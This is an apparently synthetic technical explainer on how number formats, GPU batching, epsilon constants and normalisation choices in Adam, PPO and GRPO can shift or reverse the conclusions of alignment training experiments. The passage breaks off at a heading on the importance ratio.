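# Small numerical choices that change the conclusions of AI alignment experiments

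## How computers round numbers, and where small constants enter an experiment

AI alignment researchers test whether AI models behave as their developers intend, and compare methods of training them to do so. Their results are mostly numbers produced by a very long chain of computer arithmetic, and details of that arithmetic can change the results. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a language model by reward. With numbers stored in a format called bf16, only one of the corrections tested kept training from collapsing. With fp16, a format of the same size, the methods performed almost identically.

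Papers often leave out details such as the number format, a constant added to a denominator, the quantity that divides a score, or the exact wording of an algorithm. Most of these details affect results through mechanisms simple enough to follow by hand.

### Number formats and the rounding step

A computer stores a fractional number in a form like scientific notation, but in base 2. One bit holds the sign, a group of exponent bits holds the power of two, which sets the number's size, and the fraction bits hold its digits. The value is ± 1.f × 2ᵉ, where f is the fraction and e is the exponent. Adding exponent bits widens the range of sizes a format can cover, while adding fraction bits reduces the gap between neighbouring numbers.

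The rounding step is the gap between two neighbouring numbers that a format can represent. The computer normally rounds a result that falls between them to the nearer one. Three number formats matter here.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Range (normal positive numbers) | Rounding step near 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000019 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.00006 to 65,504 | 0.016 |
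| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.125 |

Developers adopted bf16 because it covers nearly the same range as fp32 in half the memory. With fp16, they have to multiply the training signal by a large factor and divide it out later to keep small values from rounding to zero. But bf16's rounding errors are about eight times as large as fp16's for values that both formats can hold, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026).

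The step also grows with the size of the number. In bf16 it is 2ᵉ⁻⁷ for values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, so the step is 0.125 at 20 and 256 at 40,000. The 40,000 example comes from a real training run. *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a vision system that learns where to look, describes scores so large that the top few rounded to the same value in 10–25% of the system's probability maps. Computing that part in fp32 removed the ties, but the rounding alone did not explain the system's drop in performance.

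Language models compute scores of the same kind. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant 2.718… to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. Many evaluators prefer this to drawing tokens at random because the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

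Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.00. bf16 can't represent any number between 20.0 and 20.125, so both logits round to 20.0, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen. In fp16 the first logit rounds to 20.047 and remains higher. Rounding can also widen a gap. If the first logit were 20.07, bf16 would round it up to 20.125, nearly doubling the true gap.

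Exact ties for the top token are rare, but they account for a large share of the places where rounding changes a model's output. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, in bf16 through several mathematically equivalent procedures and found the first token where the texts diverged. Exact ties occurred at only 1.5% of all positions, but at 39.2% of the positions where texts diverged. No text diverged where the top token led by more than 0.375, and the median lead over all positions was 3.12. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found a similar pattern when they changed the number format. They ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 maths problems in both bf16 and fp16. The two texts differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top bf16 logits were exactly tied at the step they examined.

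So rounding is unlikely to change any given token. But a long answer has many tokens, and changing just one can alter the rest of the text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In one of Khan and Kumar R's comparisons, 32% of answers had changed by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds three numbers can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, use 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 as an example. In bf16, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 then gives 1.0078. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives a result that rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1.0 again. Neither result matches the true sum, 1.0043. In fp32, both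 orders give the same answer.

Adding more numbers increases the number of possible results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a program shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The exact sum was zero, but the program produced 102 different results.

A language model computes many such sums, since every logit is the sum of a long list of products. A GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models, saves time by computing partial sums on separate cores and then combining them. The program that does this is called a kernel, and libraries contain many kernels for the same operation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the shape of the data, the number format and the version of the library normally determine which kernel is used.

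Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, is part of that shape. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, and each core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores. The inputs and formula are the same, but the additions happen in a different order, which changes the last digits.

Researchers disagree about where the variation comes from. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for ordinary text generation, which it says rarely involves any operation whose order depends on timing. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. Khan and Kumar R's control fits that view. An unchanged rerun altered none of 60 answers, while processing four prompts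 together altered 104 of 150. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to each user. A researcher on private hardware may see repeated runs agree exactly and not realize that a colleague who uses another batch size will get different text.

A system is batch-invariant if its result for one input does not depend on how many other inputs it processes at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels and tested them on a large model, Qwen3-235B, by requesting 1,000 greedy answers to one prompt about Richard Feynman. Standard kernels produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible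 RL Training* (2025) reports that batch invariance slowed most workloads by 25% to 45%.

Batch-invariant code can still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. Large models are often split so that each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. For some layers, each GPU multiplies its slice of the input by its slice of the weights, and the results are summed across GPUs. The number of GPUs therefore changes how the additions are grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same maths prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs in each case. They fix this by using the same tree of pairwise additions for any number of GPUs.

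Even computing the same formula in a different way can change a model's output. The textbook version of attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier tokens, rounds its intermediate results, while faster versions keep them in fp32. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports that the two approaches agree when everything runs in fp32, but in bf16 they produce a different greedy token on 8.0% of prompts.

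### Epsilon, normalisation and KL divergence

An epsilon is a small constant, typically between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁵, that programmers add to a denominator or inside a square root or logarithm so that the computer never divides by zero or returns an infinite value. For example, when a program divides a score by its spread plus an epsilon of 10⁻⁶, the epsilon has almost no effect if the spread is 1 but halves the result if the spread is also 10⁻⁶. An epsilon therefore matters when the data are nearly constant, which can happen often in training.

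The position of epsilon also matters. If the variance is zero and epsilon is 10⁻⁶, adding epsilon inside the square root gives a denominator of 0.001, while adding it outside gives 0.000001, a thousand times smaller. In fp16, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ gives no protection against division by zero, because it is below the smallest positive number the format can represent and rounds to zero. Published formulas often omit epsilon. For example, the code that Thinking Machines Lab prints for RMSNorm, a standard layer that divides a model's internal values by their root mean square, has no epsilon and would multiply zero by infinity if the input were all zeros. The code is meant to explain the order of addition, and working libraries do include an epsilon, but someone rebuilding the layer from the printed formula would have to guess its size.

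Normalisation means rescaling a quantity, for instance by a standard deviation, a length or a baseline score, so that values become comparable. It usually affects the result. If a model gives a 10-token answer a total log-probability of −12 and a 20-token answer a total of −20, it prefers the short answer by total log-probability but the long one by log-probability per token (−1.2 against −1.0). Both are reasonable ways to measure a preference, and readers can't tell which one a paper used if it says only "log-probability".

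Alignment training usually starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and developers want to know how far training has moved it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to an output y, and q(y) the probability that the starting model gave it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. If the starting model split its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model puts 90% on one of them, the KL divergence is 0.37. Many training methods subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, which discourages the model from earning reward with text the starting model would hardly ever have written.

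KL divergence also depends on conventions. Swapping p and q in the example changes it from 0.37 to 0.51. Some researchers report it per token and others per answer, which is another choice of normalisation. If the starting model gave an output a probability of zero, perhaps through rounding, and the trained model gives it 1%, the formula is infinite unless an epsilon is added to the denominator. That output then adds 0.14 to the total with an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and 0.23 with one of 10⁻¹².

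Researchers also use the same measure to quantify numerical disagreement between two programs running the same weights. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, computed it between a program generating text and one training the model. This use is easy to confuse with the first, but it has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

### Shift, rank change and reversal

Each of the following cases has one of three grades, based on how much the numerical detail changed the outcome. A **shift** means that a figure changed. Qi and colleagues tested one set of weights in three formats on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark. It scored 22.6 in bf16, 20.1 in fp16 and 22.3 in fp32. They judged performance across the formats to be largely comparable, which seems reasonable for a gap of 2.5 points on a test of 30 problems.

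A **rank change** occurs when the things being compared swap places. If three training methods score 70, 64 and 63, and a corrected calculation gives 70, 63 and 64, the second and third methods have changed rank. If a paper claimed only that the first method is best, its conclusion still holds.

A **reversal** occurs when the stated conclusion no longer holds, even if the ranking stays the same. For example, a lead that shrinks from four points to one leaves the order unchanged, but it no longer supports a claim of superiority if scores vary by three points anyway. This background variation, measured when nothing of interest has changed, is called the noise floor, and it can be high. Yuan and colleagues ran one model on AIME 2024 in bf16 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was about nine percentage points.

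### From the training run to the published score

One version of the experiment by Qi and colleagues includes most of the steps that involve small numerical choices. The task was mathematics, but reward-based alignment training uses the same steps.

1. **Loading the model.** The researchers start from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The number format enters here and affects every later step.
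2. **Generating answers.** A program built for speed, vLLM, writes eight answers to each of 64 questions. Batch size, GPU count and the choice of kernels all influence which tokens come out.
3. **Turning rewards into a training signal.** Each answer earns a reward, and the program subtracts an average for the group of eight. Some versions of the algorithm also divide by the group's standard deviation plus an epsilon. The version that Qi and colleagues used does not, though both kinds go by nearly the same name, GRPO. Its formula does contain the letter ε, but there it sets a limit on how far one update may go and has nothing to do with division by zero.
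4. **Recomputing probabilities.** A second program, PyTorch FSDP, works out how likely the model was to write each token. With identical weights it should agree with vLLM, and because of rounding it does not quite. The gap is the training-inference mismatch. Several of the methods correct for it by weighting each answer, or each token, by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a limit of 3. Here exact wording matters. Under one rule a ratio of 5 counts as 3, and under another the program discards it.
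5. **Updating the weights.** An optimiser, commonly Adam, divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus its own epsilon. The new weight then has to fit the number format, and a very small update can vanish.
6. **Testing.** The trained model answers the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where a single answer is worth 3.3 points. All the choices of the second step return, along with the choice between greedy decoding and random sampling.
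7. **Computing the score.** For mathematics this is the share of correct answers. In a safety evaluation it might be the share of harmful answers, often as judged by another model, and the authors must decide what to divide by and how to count refusals or unreadable replies. Interpretability researchers take a different route from the same weights. They record the model's internal activations and train a probe, a small classifier, to detect something such as deception in them, and the activations carry the rounding of whatever format and kernels produced them.

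## Epsilons and normalisation in training algorithms

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error or reward on the current batch of data. The optimiser uses these gradients to update the weights. Many developers of language models use the optimiser Adam or its close variant AdamW, both of which have an epsilon in their divisor. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main libraries for training neural networks, add this epsilon at different points in the calculation.

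### Two versions of Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Here t counts the steps, and β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. With a learning rate α, the change to the weight is

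−α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

If the gradient stays constant and epsilon is negligible, the fraction is 1 or −1, so each weight moves by the full learning rate whether its gradient is large or small.

The paper that introduced Adam gives this formula as its main algorithm, and then a rearranged version that adds epsilon to the uncorrected √vₜ. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains that PyTorch follows the main algorithm and TensorFlow the rearranged one. Multiplying the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) makes the two easy to compare:

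PyTorch: −α · m̂ √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√vₜ + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

TensorFlow: −α · m̂ √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√vₜ + ε)

The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam differ only in the constant added to the denominator. At step t, PyTorch's effective constant is epsilon times √(1 − β₂ᵗ), while TensorFlow's is epsilon itself. With β₂ = 0.999, that factor is 0.032 at step 1, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000, so the two constants still differ at the end of a run of a few hundred steps.

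Suppose the epsilon and the gradient are both 10⁻⁵ at the first step. In PyTorch, √v̂ is 10⁻⁵, so the weight moves by 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵) = 0.50 times the learning rate. In TensorFlow, √v₁ is 3.16 × 10⁻⁷, so the weight moves by 3.16 × 10⁻⁷ / (3.16 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵) = 0.031 times the learning rate. The first update is therefore 16 times as large in PyTorch. With a gradient of 0.01, the weight would move by 0.999 times the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.97 times in TensorFlow, so the choice matters mainly for weights with small gradients.

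Some papers, such as *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), print a third version, in which epsilon is added to v̂ inside the square root. Implementing that formula literally would give an update of 0.003 times the learning rate from the same numbers.

### A replication of OpenAI's 2019 code

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to score highly with the second. OpenAI released code for an early version in 2019. It used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one batch of data can push the model by clipping the ratio between each token's probability before and after an update, here at 20% either way.

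In 2023, Hugging Face, which maintains widely used training libraries, rebuilt OpenAI's TensorFlow code in PyTorch. Its team first got the original program running again and saved the prompts, responses and rewards, along with measurements from the first two epochs (passes over a batch). The team then ran the new version on the same data, once with PyTorch's Adam and once with a custom Adam that used TensorFlow's formula.

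| After two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence was about 6 times as large and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. The last column is the strongest evidence that epsilon was responsible, because changing this one formula brought the figures almost back to the original values, even though the two libraries differ in many other ways.

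The effect on complete training runs depended on the model. On GPT-2, performance was roughly similar with either optimiser. On GPT-2 XL, a much larger version, PyTorch's Adam produced spikes in KL. In one run of a task that rewarded positive sentiment, KL reached 17.5, although the program was adjusting its penalty to keep KL near 6. Hugging Face suggests that the error can compound, because an overly large first update raises the KL penalty in the next reward calculation.

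This is a shift on GPT-2 and a large shift on GPT-2 XL. Someone who ran only the PyTorch version might have concluded that this kind of training moves larger models too far from their starting point, but the comparison revealed the problem before anyone drew that conclusion.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced OpenAI's work on training models to summarise Reddit posts. They list an AdamW epsilon of 10⁻⁵ beside the learning rate for the supervised and reward models. They trained with four random seeds, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

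### When Adam's epsilon matters

PyTorch still follows the main algorithm, with a default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, according to NVIDIA's *Epsilon ε in Adam optimizer*. When Hugging Face made its comparison, TensorFlow 2 still used the rearranged form. Both libraries let the user set epsilon as a single number, so a value copied from one to the other has a different effect early in training. No single replacement value can fix this, because the conversion factor changes at every step.

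Epsilon also changes how much Adam's updates depend on the size of the gradient. When epsilon is tiny, the updates depend on the gradient's sign and hardly at all on its size. When it is large, they become proportional to the gradient, as in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ on the first training step. In PyTorch's version of Adam, with an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, they move by 1.00 and 0.99 times the learning rate. With an epsilon of 10⁻², they move by 0.09 and 0.0001 times the learning rate, so the first moves about 900 times as far as the second.

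Changing Adam's epsilon changed how it ranked against SGD in an interpretability method. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each part of a language model to find which parts cause a given output. When the parts were individual neurons, Adam with the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸ did worse than SGD. With 10⁻², it beat SGD on the benchmark's main measure and matched it on a second one. Arora et al. attribute this to the default discarding the sizes of the gradients, which carry information about each neuron's importance. When the parts were whole attention heads and layers, the choice hardly mattered, with average scores of 2.06 for Adam with 10⁻⁸, 2.01 for Adam with 10⁻² and 2.00 for SGD.

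Sources disagree about whether to raise or lower Adam's epsilon. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) recommends a larger value for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and raising epsilon made this less common. The paper suggests that with a tiny epsilon, Adam keeps taking full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. NVIDIA, however, says that 10⁻¹⁵ has given better results than the default of 10⁻⁸ in training large models, whose gradients can be so small that the default suppresses useful updates. Neither source gives figures to support its recommendation, so both are best treated as reports from experience.

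In tests of ordinary language-model training, epsilon makes little difference over a wide range. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) varied it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ at the best learning rate. The loss (prediction error) changed by less than 0.07 at two model sizes, and the paper's conclusion about which learning rate to use held. At 10⁻⁴, the loss rose by 0.10 on the smaller model and 0.30 on the larger. Removing epsilon altogether is riskier. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026), standard Adam with an epsilon of zero produced invalid numbers at all three settings tested, while every nonzero value gave a usable model.

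*A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε* (2026) offers a reason why researchers often see an effect when they raise epsilon above 10⁻⁸ but none when they lower it. At learning rates of 0.001 to 0.01, Adam's own small oscillations keep the denominator above roughly 10⁻⁹, so reducing epsilon has little effect. This floor is proportional to the learning rate. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would put the floor near 10⁻¹², so smaller values of epsilon could affect training. This estimate is extrapolated from a small mathematical test problem, and in real runs the random choice of training examples raises the floor.

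Two training runs with different epsilons soon reach different weights and receive different gradients, so comparing the complete runs can't show how much of the difference comes directly from epsilon. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) separates epsilon's direct effect from the effect of the changed gradients by recording, during one run, the updates that the same gradients would have produced with another epsilon.

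### Whitening rewards and advantages

A reward model's scores have no natural scale. Doubling them all would not change how the model ranks texts, but would halve the relative weight of the KL penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code therefore rescaled the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the starting model.

It then applied a second adjustment, called whitening, to each small batch during training. Whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it as an aid to stability. OpenAI's code whitens both the rewards and the advantages, which measure how much better an outcome was than expected. It then adds the original mean back to the rewards.

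The divisor is √(variance + 10⁻⁸). Because the epsilon is inside the square root, it acts like adding 10⁻⁴ to the standard deviation when the values are almost constant.

TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute variance differently. TensorFlow's function divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, n (the population variance), while PyTorch by default divides by n − 1 (the sample variance). Hugging Face compares them on nine rewards running from 1.2 to 2.0, where the population variance is 0.0667 and the sample variance is 0.0750. After whitening with the mean added back, the gaps between rewards differ by only 6% between the two methods, although the lowest reward is 0.051 with the population variance and 0.139 with the sample variance.

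Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the variance makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), a difference of 41% for two values, 7% for eight and 0.1% for 512. If every batch has the same size and the mean is subtracted, this only multiplies all the advantages by a constant. Adam cancels most of this scaling, because multiplying every gradient by the same number changes m̂ and √v̂ equally. The choice of variance formula therefore usually shifts results only slightly.

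It is less clear whether whitening itself matters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found similar PPO training curves with and without reward scaling, contradicting earlier work on other reinforcement learning tasks. Whitening can still make a comparison uneven if only one method uses it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative to PPO. It notes that the PPO code in TRL, a Hugging Face library, whitens advantages, and it describes this step as important. The new method has no equivalent, and the paper says that finding one might improve it significantly. Any difference between the two methods therefore includes an unknown effect from whitening.

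### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

PPO usually needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning models, avoids this by comparing each answer with the others in its group. In the version that divides by the standard deviation, an answer i with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε),

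where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The program applies the same advantage to every token of the answer, then divides the answer's total contribution by its length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise dividing by the standard deviation and by length, and propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both. They object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, since the standard deviation for those questions is small.

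Consider two questions with eight answers each, scored 1 if correct and 0 if not.

| | One correct in eight | Four correct in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Advantage of a correct answer, with division | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| Advantage of an incorrect answer, with division | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Advantage of a correct answer, without division | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Advantage of an incorrect answer, without division | −0.125 | −0.50 |
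| Strength of the whole update, with division | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Strength of the whole update, without division | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The last two rows use a result from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, a question's total update is the contrast between its correct and incorrect answers multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the question's rewards. Without GRPO's division by σ, the multiplier is σ². If k of G answers are correct, σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

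*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that very easy and very hard questions get systematically larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the table, this is true of the single correct answer, which gets 2.65 compared with 1.00. But the seven incorrect answers get smaller advantages, and the evenly split question still has the stronger update, although the division reduces its lead from 2.3 times to 1.5 times.

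Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards also changes what training maximises. In large groups, training maximises the success rate p without the division and 2 arcsin √p with it. With the division, raising one question's success rate from 5% to 10% counts about twice as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%.

To estimate the size of the effect, Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for one model. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the simulated problems reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it, which favours the original formula, with the division, for anyone who cares most about hard problems.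 However, each simulated problem had its own single adjustable number, so learning one could not help with another, whereas in a language model it might.

### Nearly equal rewards

When eight answers each receive a reward of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33. Adding an epsilon of 10⁻⁴ to this standard deviation reduces the advantages by 0.03%. If all eight rewards are equal, the numerator is zero, so any positive epsilon gives an advantage of zero.

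Learned reward models give continuous scores, which can be much closer together. Suppose two answers score 0.5000 and 0.5001. Each is 0.00005 from the mean, and the population standard deviation is also 0.00005. An epsilon of 10⁻⁴ gives advantages of about ±0.33, and one of 10⁻⁸ gives about ±1. Rewards of 0 and 1 would also give about ±1, so the smaller epsilon gives a trivial difference in score the same weight as the difference between complete failure and complete success. With the sample standard deviation instead, the advantages would be about ±0.29 and ±0.71. If the program stored the scores in bf16 or fp16, both would round to 0.5 and the advantages would be zero.

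For this pair, the choice of epsilon makes a threefold difference. Its effect on a finished model depends on how often the reward model scores answers almost equally, and on whether such small score differences are meaningful.

### Does reinforcement learning lengthen reasoning?

The division by length bears on a better-known claim about R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The model's answers became steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at greater length and to check its own work.

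Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO can also produce longer answers because it divides each answer's loss by its length. Suppose two incorrect answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, so training discourages short incorrect answers more strongly than long ones. It also encourages short correct answers more strongly than long ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

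PPO code had the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and all of them divided by response length even though the published PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and dividing by it has no such effect. Two earlier replications of the R1-Zero result had used PPO code of this kind, so neither ruled out the length bias.

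To test the explanation, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B model on competition maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers became longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward improved more slowly, GRPO's answers kept growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and overall accuracy held up. A Llama model with extra training on maths text also gave longer answers under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

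These results are consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning can lengthen answers. For these models, they reverse the conclusion that continued lengthening shows improving reasoning, because changing the formula removed much of the late growth without reducing accuracy. For accuracy, the change is at most a shift. The experiment didn't retrain R1-Zero, so it leaves open how much of that model's growth came from the bias. It also removed both divisions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of length normalisation.

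*RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than on correct answers alone. This fits the proposed explanation that weakly penalised mistakes cause the growth in length, although adding incorrect answers changes more than the length penalty.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether the bias had affected its results on the separate roles of correct and incorrect answers in training. Repeating the experiment with the corrected formula produced the same trends, and the paper kept its conclusion.

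### Later tests of the two divisions

The corrections often make little difference to accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalisation one part at a time while training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths for 80 steps. Standard GRPO scored 0.526 in one run, and Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed by about as much as they differed from standard GRPO, so the results show no reliable advantage for Dr. GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found GRPO with length normalisation less stable, but gave no figures.

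*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size, which lets training take larger steps on questions where the rewards vary little. *SocialRL* (2026) adds that when the spread of rewards is fixed, a different learning rate can compensate for the division, because dividing only rescales the gradient, apart from an error that shrinks as the group grows. The disagreement is therefore about training on many questions with different spreads, where no single learning rate can undo the reweighting.

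Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. But the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76% with the division and 0% without it. The model trained without the division learned to make correct calls but never improved its formatting. This result is evidence against treating Dr. GRPO as general advice to drop the division, but it does not contradict Liu and colleagues' own experiment, which used a single right-or-wrong reward.

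The opposite failure appears when a model has to state its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes. They rewarded each model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which in theory encourages honest estimates. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

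| | Calibration error, GRPO with division | GRPO without division | PPO | Accuracy, with / without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Gene-editing experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

For example, suppose an event occurs 80% of the time, and the model predicts 0.8 in one answer and 0.9 in the other. The 0.9 answer scores 0.12 higher when the event occurs and 0.69 lower when it doesn't. It scores 0.04 lower on average, so training should favour 0.8. But dividing by the pair's standard deviation always gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The 0.9 answer scores higher 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

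A researcher comparing standard GRPO with PPO would conclude that GRPO is unsuitable for training calibrated models. Removing one division from GRPO makes the two almost equal, which reverses that conclusion. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the reversal. Bereket and Leskovec name alignment to human preferences as another task with random outcomes, since people often disagree when asked the same question, but they did not test it.

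*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examined a related case, in which an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, for example through a bonus for diversity. With four answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changed the predicted final probability of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. In the paper's broader comparison, however, the division changed GRPO's results by at most 9 points. This shifted the scores, but GRPO still fell short of the paper's own method wherever it had before.

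## Number formats in reinforcement learning and the comparison of training methods

PPO and GRPO both use the probability that the model assigned to each token it generated. The program that generates the text and the program that trains the model can compute different values for this probability. This gap, called the training-inference mismatch, depends partly on the number format. In some experiments, the format has determined which training methods appear to work.

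### How the two programs come to disagree

At the start of a training step, the trainer sends a copy of the weights to the generator, a separate program such as vLLM. The generator writes answers one token at a time and records the probability of each token it picks. Once the answers have rewards, the trainer computes the probabilities of all the tokens in each finished answer in parallel, because it needs them to work out the gradients.

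The generator and the trainer use different kernels, so their rounding errors differ. These differences carry through the layers, so the final probabilities differ slightly. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in bf16. The generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The trainer's probabilities were almost identical at most positions, but where the generator had picked "that", the trainer assigned 56% probability to a colon followed by a line break.

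Gaps this large are rare. In a training run on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach about 1.0 in log-probability, which means one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

### The importance ratio

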